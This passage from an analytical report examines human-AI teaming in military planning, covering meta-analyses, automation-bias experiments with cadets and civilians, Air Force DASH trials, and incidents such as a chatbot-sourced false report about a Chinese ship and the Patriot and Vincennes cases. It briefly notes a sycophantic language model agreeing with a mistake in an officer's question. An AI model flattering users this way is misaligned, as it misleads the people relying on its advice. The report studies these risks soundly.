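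Teams scored 0.27 below their better member when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The tool may therefore help a battalion staff more with drafting a course of action, which seems closer to the creation tasks, than with choosing between the road and the ford. However, none of these experiments tested an operation order.

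Team performance also depended on whether the person or the machine was better alone. When the machine was better, teams fell 0.54 short of it, and when the person was better, teams beat both by 0.46. The review cites experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same machine accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the machine 73 percent and the team 69 percent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the machine 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine on it. If so, inexperienced planners may be worse at judging when to trust an AI adviser.

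The average does not hold for every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the same review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer systems or different tasks could explain the difference.

### Newer experiments with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. Only 171 of those effect sizes, about 9 percent, came with a measurement of the AI alone. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so the results don't clearly show that teamwork has become better or worse.

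The new analysis warrants more caution than the old one because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Their average also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which a commander would not treat as interchangeable.

In one medical study, access to GPT-4 added little to doctors' performance. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Goh and colleagues found that doctors using the model had a median score of 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 percent for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors using it may have rejected good answers or asked questions that did not produce them.

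*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that shows how advice can weaken the person's contribution. It gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as facts, reasoning and unsafe actions, and took the most common answer from groups of three. Without help, the groups were right 62.5 percent of the time and the AI 65.3 percent, but they often erred on different questions. The groups were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78 percent.

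The researchers then showed people three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent. But people started to share the model's mistakes, and their accuracy on questions the AI had got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. On the other questions, it rose by 7.3 points. These figures imply that the share of all questions on which people could still correct the AI fell from 12.7 to about 7 percent. Shi and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish cause, so part of the drop may have another explanation.

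Having people and machines answer separately and then combining their answers does not reliably solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for choosing between the two answers, and the best rule in each setup still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of business ventures' outcomes, where adding the best human's forecasts to the best model's brought no gain. In both studies the humans had useful information, or at least some skill, but the combination rule did not identify when to use it.

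A person and a language model can, however, decide better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people in a classroom play a game of repeatedly ordering stock for profit. A standard formula recommended each order. People who saw only that recommendation scored 0.466 on a normalized profit scale, and a language model that used the formula without human help scored 0.482. When the model recommended an order, explained it and left the decision to the person, the score rose to 0.534, about 11 percent above the model alone.

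People helped most where the model missed something, such as a lost shipment that would never arrive. When they gave only general guidance every four rounds and let the model place the orders, the combination scored 0.464, no better than the model alone. No group worked entirely without software, so the "human" score is that of a person with a simpler tool. For a military staff, the result supports reviewing individual decisions, when there is time, over approving a general approach and letting the model carry it out.

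### Military trials

Few military experiments measure decision quality with and without a tool. In *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance*, Frame and colleagues (2024) gave people a task close to a military staff's work: planning routes for gathering intelligence. Two trucks had to reach places of interest, some of which allowed collection only at certain times, and new requests could force a change of plan.

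In the first experiment, each map showed two routes, one for each truck, and participants picked the best combination. Use of the decision aid was associated with greater reliance on rules of thumb, which led to better routes. In the second experiment, each map showed a single route and participants chose the best two in sequence. The aid improved these decisions directly and made the work feel less demanding. Both results concern augmentation, which means that they compare people using the aid with people working alone. The first also suggests that an aid can help without making people think harder, because participants did better by simplifying the problem.

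A tool can even make people perform worse than they would without it. *Supporting dynamic change detection*, an older experiment that did not involve AI, tested an extra display meant to help participants notice changes during a simulated naval defense task. Hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often when participants had the display (an effect of 0.77 standard deviations). The display raised their workload, and watching it may have taken attention away from the aircraft.

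The most publicized military figures come from the US Air Force's 2025 DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, software developers had two weeks to build tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, said that some of the tools' plans were not viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

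The U.S. Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable and puts the software's accuracy on a par with that of people. It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and projects that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, a figure the tool did not reach during the trial.

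The third trial produced a much larger gap between people and machines. Henley reports in the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 percent. Six companies and an Air Force innovation team built the tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part.

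The comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 percent by chance. That effect is too small to explain a 49-point gap, but without the other tools' scores, a staff cannot tell how well a tool would perform if they chose it before seeing the results.

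The people also worked under handicaps, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the program and was quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had already cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives for its software. In combat, a staff would have to do this preparation itself or use the tool without it.

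The result still has some value despite those handicaps, because stress and unfamiliar problems are common in war, and software that stores every missile's range has a real advantage there. However, the Air Force organized the trial, judged the plans and announced the result, and no independent team has confirmed it yet. Producing courses of action is also only one of the program's 13 steps toward an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

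The published results include no score for people and tools working together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that operators expected to improve the plans. But if a tool is right 97 percent of the time and reviewers repair 40 percent of its errors, the overruling formula shows that they must spoil fewer than about 1.2 percent of its good plans to do better than the tool alone. People who found these problems hard to solve might struggle to stay below that, although recognizing a good plan can be easier than writing one.

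### When teams gain, and what combat takes away

People add most when they have information that the machine lacks. A sergeant who saw the river rising this morning can correct a tool that has only last week's survey. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people and models were less correlated (0.41) than those of two different models (0.60), so a person offered a more independent check than a second model. Campagner and colleagues found that a person and an AI can still decide better together than either alone despite some automation bias, if their errors remain different enough.

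Combat can remove that independence. If the enemy parks dummy vehicles by the ford, the tool may count them as a company, and the intelligence officer who checks the count against the same drone images will probably agree. CSET lists deception and gaps in sensor coverage among the reasons military data can be skewed, and notes that combat data is scarce. In war, tools also face conditions that differ from their training data. That could restore the human advantage that was associated with synergy in the 2024 review, but only if the officer assesses the new situation better than the software does. The third DASH trial showed that unfamiliar conditions can also badly hurt people's performance.

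An officer who can easily check the AI's answer doesn't have to guess when to overrule it. Adding up the trucks' fuel again takes no longer in combat, but sending a patrol to check a ford becomes more dangerous, and there is less time to do it.

Feedback teaches people when a tool tends to fail. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice. Participants had little chance to learn how reliable the machine was, so the review may understate what an experienced team can do.

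The difference between results with and without feedback was largest where the machine also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with synergy of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they did not. An explanation may simply persuade people unless they can find out whether it was right. However, the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so the link may have another cause.

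Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps less when it is late or noisy. The inventory players saw the demand after every order. The battalion's logistics officer gets similar feedback when he compares predicted fuel use with what the trucks burned, but the operations officer never learns how the rejected road attack would have gone. The plan he chose may also fail because of bad luck or succeed despite bad advice. An exercise can give him quicker feedback, but only on how the tool performs against an exercise opponent.

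Of the conditions that help a person and an AI decide well together, combat threatens the division of work least. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams whose members handled different parts of a task did better on both benchmarks, but the comparison was exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain the result. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. A staff could let the software calculate march times while the officers judge the enemy's intentions. This would remove many occasions for officers to overrule the software on the task it does best.

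Nearly all the experiments on synergy used civilians, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which West Point cadets showed less automation bias than the public.

### When speed is worth some accuracy

Both benchmarks can undervalue a fast tool if they measure only accuracy. A good plan is useless if it arrives after the enemy has left, so a commander could reasonably accept more errors to decide earlier.

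Suppose a tool immediately produces a plan that has a 70 percent chance of being sound, while the staff needs 16 minutes to write one with an 85 percent chance. The target is a moving enemy column, which has a 50 percent chance of being out of reach by the time the staff finishes. If a sound plan gains *G* and a faulty one loses *H*, acting immediately is worth 0.7*G* − 0.3*H* on average. Waiting is worth half of 0.85*G* − 0.15*H*, assuming the staff does nothing if the column has gone. Acting immediately is therefore better as long as *H* is less than about 1.2 times *G*. The commander should use the tool's plan if a faulty plan would only waste a little fuel, but wait for the staff if it could send aircraft against a civilian convoy.

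The advertised speeds also leave out the review that Claude said people would still have to do. An officer who spends a minute and a half on each of the ten plans from the second DASH trial needs 15 minutes, almost as long as the human staff took to write three. Review takes longer as output grows, and two vendors in that trial each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be faulty, and nobody could check all 300 for subtle errors at that pace.

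A quick check for the most harmful errors may be a sensible compromise when a few minutes matter. The battalion planning its attack on the bridge has a day and a half, so it gains very little by accepting a less accurate plan to save 16 minutes.

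## Why do people follow wrong advice, and how often do soldiers do it?

An officer with a day and a half to plan an attack can still accept a wrong answer he had time to check. Lack of skill only partly explains this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Researchers have looked for other causes, mostly in experiments with displays, alarms or one-line recommendations. Only a few of those experiments used language models.

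### How wrong advice gets through

Staffs use decision tools partly so that they can work on something else. If software sorts the battalion's patrol reports, the intelligence officer can start thinking about the enemy reserve, but then nobody reads the report about mines that the software misfiled. A tool can also distract staff, as the extra display did in the simulated naval defense task. A heavy workload may explain why the drone crews handled the simulated cyberattack poorly. Neither experiment involved a language model.

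Checking also takes effort and time. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had people identify aircraft in pictures, showed them a recommendation said to come from an algorithm, and let them change their answer. People changed it about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid one identifying feature completely and allowed 7 seconds instead of 10. Because both changes were made together, the study can't separate their effects. Some of the extra changes in answers were also sensible, since a person who can't see an aircraft's tail has good reason to take advice about it. For language models, the evidence on checking is mostly self-reported, as in the survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues that linked confidence in the AI to less critical thinking.

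People check automation less when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues' West Point study cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which predates chatbots and found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The effect of responsibility is less clear. Research on moral judgment, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, has found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. The research did not study decision tools, but it suggests by inference that leaving a tool's recommendation in place may feel like inaction, whereas overruling it puts the officer's own judgment on record. A staff can spread responsibility further if the captain assumes that the vendor tested the software, the major assumes that the captain checked the summary, and the commander assumes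 that both did their jobs. People can also blame themselves too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves when things went wrong and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly.

Fluent text is the cause most specific to language models. A broken sensor often gives an absurd reading, but a language model's errors usually read as well as its correct statements, so a reader can mistake good writing for knowledge of the subject. In the closest experiment, by Shi and colleagues, people became less accurate on the questions a Claude model got wrong once they saw its answers and short reasons. The experiment did not vary the quality of the writing, so the drop could have come from the reasons or just from seeing an answer. The War College player who defended a flawed plan because the machine had approved it is a single anecdote. A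 sycophantic model can add to the problem by agreeing with a mistake already in the officer's question.

### The accuracy paradox

If people check less as a tool gets better, a better tool can eventually let more errors through than a worse one. The number that get past the user is

errors that pass = *N* × (1 − *r*) × *m*

where *N* is the number of items, *r* is the share the tool gets right, and *m* is the share of its errors that the user misses. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 items, such as vehicle labels.

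| Situation | Errors by the tool | Share the user misses | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is 90% accurate, user is alert | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Tool is 99% accurate, user has relaxed | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Accuracy falls to 90% in the field, user's habits stay the same | 100 | 80% | 80 |

The better tool is an improvement as long as it stays accurate. If the enemy starts using dummy vehicles and accuracy drops to 90 percent, the relaxed user lets through four times as many errors as the alert user did with the worse tool. Because the relaxed user misses 80 percent of errors, the advantage is already gone once accuracy falls below 97.5 percent, when more errors get through than the 20 the alert user missed.

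Checking a 99 percent accurate tool less often is reasonable, but the user gets few signs when conditions change. Suppose he handles 50 items a day and catches one error every ten days on average. If the tool's accuracy drops to 90 percent, he catches about one error a day and misses four. He will probably notice the change within a week or so if he keeps a count, but he may not if he treats each error as an isolated slip.

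The research supports a narrower claim than the paradox. Lyell and Coiera compared steady high accuracy with accuracy that varied, which suggests that people stop checking a tool when it is consistent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but Lyell and Coiera's comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of consistency. It also gives no reason to expect miss rates as different as 20 and 80 percent.

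### Nine countries and a little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know whether people who understand AI use its advice better. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then identified ten more, five easier and five harder. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants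 could then keep or change their answer.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer in 20 percent of the rounds with an algorithm's advice. The rate rose to 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The measure of background combined familiarity (such as following news about AI), experience (such as programming), and knowledge, measured by a two-question quiz that only 25 of 9,016 people got entirely right. The rise was steepest when people were ranked by familiarity alone, from 19 percent to 29, before the rate fell back to 22.

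Horowitz and Kahn explain the rise with what psychologists call the beginner's bubble. People who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it. Those who have learned a little feel they understand it but don't yet know where it fails. With more experience, they learn when to check it. The results fit this account, but the survey could not test it directly because it did not measure how much people overestimated their understanding.

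The fall among experts is less certain than the rise. The study's published coefficients give 16 percent for a score of 1 on the scale, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the same equation gives about 19 percent, roughly the rate for people with no background.

These rates also count people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so a high rate does not necessarily mean over-reliance. The results for people who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that were improvements rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

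Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people changed their answers. When an algorithm advised them, people who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, hardly better than guessing, so many participants had little reason to prefer their own answer. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, mainly among people who already trusted AI. People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

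### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public would do this simple task much as soldiers would. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

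The researchers thought that officers under pressure to decide quickly might rely on a machine more than civilians do, or that their training might make them more careful. To find out, they looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder ones nobody could fully check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
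| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The cadets made commission errors less than half as often as the civilians, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (*p* < 0.001).

The estimated rates are about twice as high as the raw ones because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. The cadets' raw rate of 3.9 percent is their 20 errors divided by all 516 rounds, roughly half of which had no wrong advice to follow. The estimates come from a statistical model that used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, across both groups. Halving the denominators raises the cadets' raw rate to 7.8 percent and the civilians' from 9.0 to 18 percent. These rates are close to the model's estimates, so its adjustments for age, sex, practice score, AI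 background and trust in AI made little difference. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know what happens when a tool is wrong. By those estimates, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians more than one time in six. The cadets' estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training with AI explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In their model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background scale and the civilians 0.25, which Kahn and colleagues take to mean that the cadets had moved further along the curve toward good calibration. But in the nine-country study's equation, reliance on AI advice peaks at about 0.42, so the cadets should have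 been among the most reliant. The comparison is rough because the later study weighted the scale differently, but it is another reason to doubt that knowledge of AI produced the result.

Skill at the task is a plausible alternative explanation. The civilians scored close to chance even in practice, when they had no time limit, and someone who is guessing has less reason to reject an algorithm's advice than someone who can read the picture. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but these are a crude measure of skill because they come from only five pictures.

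The groups also differed in survey date, nationality and sex. The civilians took the survey in 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet released, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues respond that the task needed no technical knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. But three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made the cadets more cautious even without their West Point training. The civilians came from nine countries, and most were women, whereas 72 percent of the cadets were men.

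The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, with little difference between a human adviser and an algorithm. The civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 percent). A commander would want soldiers to make this distinction, since a real tool's test results should give some indication of its accuracy. It could not help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions.

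Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the experiment could not measure omission errors, where people miss something because no tool flagged it. Participants were also not exhausted or under fire. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the reward was a small amount of course credit.

Participants saw the advice as a short label that gave the adviser's answer and showed how much testing the adviser had undergone. None of them talked to a chatbot, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". A cadet who resists a one-line label might still be persuaded by a page of fluent argument. The headline also overstates the finding, because the researchers compared two groups and trained neither. In the same article, Horowitz cautions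 that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

### How often did they reject correct advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4 percent of rounds against 45.1 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups. At face value, the cadets rejected about eleven correct recommendations for every wrong one they followed.

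That ratio is probably much too high. The study counts a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person did not switch. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 of 1,180 rounds. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the algorithm's. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw the same answer from the algorithm, and kept it would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

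The size of the result supports the same conclusion. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89 percent. A rate that high is rather hard to believe unless most of their first answers were already right. A better measure of aversion would count only people who were wrong and then received the right answer. Kahn and colleagues note that some participants may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

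### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers more senior than cadets, who have not yet run a staff. The survey took place at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, and most of the officers were aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that Army forces were using in a large war, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as precision and the number of civilian deaths. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes the average rating.

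The five-point ratings became a scale from 0 to 1, so one step is 0.25. These were some of the effects:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
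| Use for intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Officers did not trust a technology more when an adversary had it, and their trust did not depend on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space.

The officers trusted more precise systems more, as calibrated trust requires, but even the largest improvement in precision raised average trust by less than half a step. Some officers had reservations that no test result would remove. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko argues that such findings contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

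The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion because it recorded opinions, not behavior. An officer who says he distrusts AI may still accept its summary when he is tired, and in the West Point study, stated trust in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The ratings may also mix confidence in a machine's performance with moral approval of its use, which would help explain why civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Although the article is about advice on strategy, the officers rated a technology used on the battlefield, which might not give advice at all.

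Other surveys of soldiers have similar limits. Lushenko notes in *Trust but verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article on his experiment, that studies of Australian and Korean soldiers were mostly descriptive, so they cannot show what makes trust rise or fall. He also cites work by Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers' attitudes depended on much the same factors as the Americans' did.

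### Is under-use the larger problem?

Some researchers worry more that soldiers will ignore good tools. RUSI argues that too many people still do military tasks that technology does better and faster. Kahn warns against adopting AI too slowly as well as too carelessly, and thinks that insisting on human control can make accidents more likely by adding to the load on people under stress. Rejected advice may also get less attention than it deserves, since people judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action. Kahn and colleagues say that aversion to automation can do just as much harm as over-reliance, citing the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct identification in 1988.

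Experiments on human-AI teams give this view some support. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the machine was better than the human, teams did much worse than the machine alone, so people must often have failed to use good advice. Doctors with access to GPT-4 also scored far below the model alone. But researchers could identify this as under-use only because they knew the right answers and had measured the machine's accuracy. When a machine forecasts enemy intentions, a military staff seldom knows the right answer or how accurate the machine is, so it cannot tell whether an officer who rejects the forecast is being stubborn or using good judgment.

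The harm each mistake does matters as much as how often it happens. In aircraft identification, both kinds of mistake can kill, because a crew may let an attacker through by rejecting a correct warning or shoot down a friendly aircraft by accepting a false one. For the battalion, accepting a wrong answer is much worse. With the invented losses from the bridge mission, ignoring a correct driving time wastes 20 minutes, while believing a wrong answer about the ford wastes 600. Even at the doubtful ratio of eleven rejections to one commission error, the rejections would waste 220 minutes, a little over a third of the time lost at the ford. If the tool were only calculating driving times, under-use would be the larger problem, and the staff would do better to stop second-guessing it.

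## What happened when military personnel misjudged a machine's output?

A handful of real cases can show how a wrong output got past the people who were supposed to check it, but they cannot give an error rate. These errors come to light one at a time, usually because people died or someone spoke to a reporter, and nobody counts the days on which the same tools worked. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers know which advice was wrong because they planted it.

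### A Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN reported on September 18 that the claim came from a chatbot. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, and its answer was wrong about what the ship carried. With AI's help, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report and sent it out.

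Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft took off, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the vessel continued on its commercial voyage, so the direct result was some wasted flying and staff time. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, but forcibly boarding a Chinese ship would at least have caused a serious diplomatic dispute.

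The format mattered because readers of a standard intelligence report normally assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. In an invented example, the manifest lists "precision valves". The chatbot answers that such valves can be used to enrich uranium and adds a detail from an intercepted call. The formatted report then says that the vessel is carrying nuclear components. A commander cannot tell which parts of that claim come from the manifest, the intercept or the model. He also never sees the analyst's question or the chat window, either of which might have made him suspicious.

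The analyst clearly relied on the chatbot too much, because an error could have led to an armed clash with China, and checking the answer meant comparing it with intelligence the military already had.

Hindustan Times reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." If so, knowing which kind it was may not help in estimating how often it errs. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, but the model could also have misread the manifest or repeated a mistake from one of its sources, and each would need a different remedy. It is also unclear why officials looked again. If a routine review caught the error, it will probably catch the next one, but if a skeptical officer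 happened to question the output, that may not happen again.

Several outlets carried the story, but they all relied on CNN's report and its four unnamed sources, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). None of these reports contains an official confirmation or denial.

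CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, but didn't say how many. Several officials in BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* say that different parts of the government use different systems and safety standards, and that there is no single framework for independently verifying the tools' output. An analyst elsewhere could therefore make the same mistake without breaking any common rule.

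### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an air-defense system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them. Depending on its settings, it either fires automatically or waits for an operator. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Believing a missile was heading for them, the crew checked for the coded reply that friendly aircraft send automatically, received none, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the criteria for classifying missiles were too broad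 for the threat in Iraq, and that training had prepared the crew to respond to threats but not to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the sky.

On April 2, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile, according to Central Command's investigation, and shot it down. Between the two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

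The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 allied sorties. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be wrong. A crew that knew only the one-in-10,000 error rate would trust those alarms far too much.

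The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. This is one of the better-documented cases because official investigators could question the crews and examine the equipment, although the public reports omit classified details. Because the weapon could fire automatically, the case is relevant to machine advice mainly through the crew operating the system in the Tornado incident, who could see its classification and had a minute to question it.

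### USS Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that there was virtually no AI at the time and that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. But the ship did have Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the data to the crew.

Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, but it gave the crew data from which they could have worked that out. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis showed when they cite the case as one in which a crew rejected a correct identification. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's official investigation, had the ship's data recordings, which showed the aircraft climbing throughout its flight and sending an identification code of a type that civilian aircraft use. Crew members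 nevertheless reported a military code, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and said the aircraft was descending toward the ship. Shortly before the launch, one report put it below 8,000 feet, while the recordings showed it at about 12,000 feet and still climbing.

Fogarty thought the military code had probably come from another plane, because an operator had left his identification equipment pointed at the airfield, which military and civilian aircraft shared. If so, the equipment read the code correctly, but from the wrong aircraft. The altitude reports are harder to explain. Fogarty thought stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. Later analysts have suggested another cause. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and someone who asked about the old number may have received data on a different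 aircraft that really was descending. Both explanations could be true, but the first would call for better training and the second for a better design.

The crew sent radio warnings, which went unanswered, and checked a schedule of commercial flights. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. But the captain had less than four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, while his ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read successive numbers from a small display and compare them.

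The investigation recommended changes to the displays, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The Navy was investigating itself, so its findings on blame warrant caution. Its account of the altitude is stronger because it rests on recordings that contradicted the ship's crew.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli intelligence system whose function is disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. After the army checked a sample of several hundred names and judged the system about 90 percent accurate, commanders approved its wide use.

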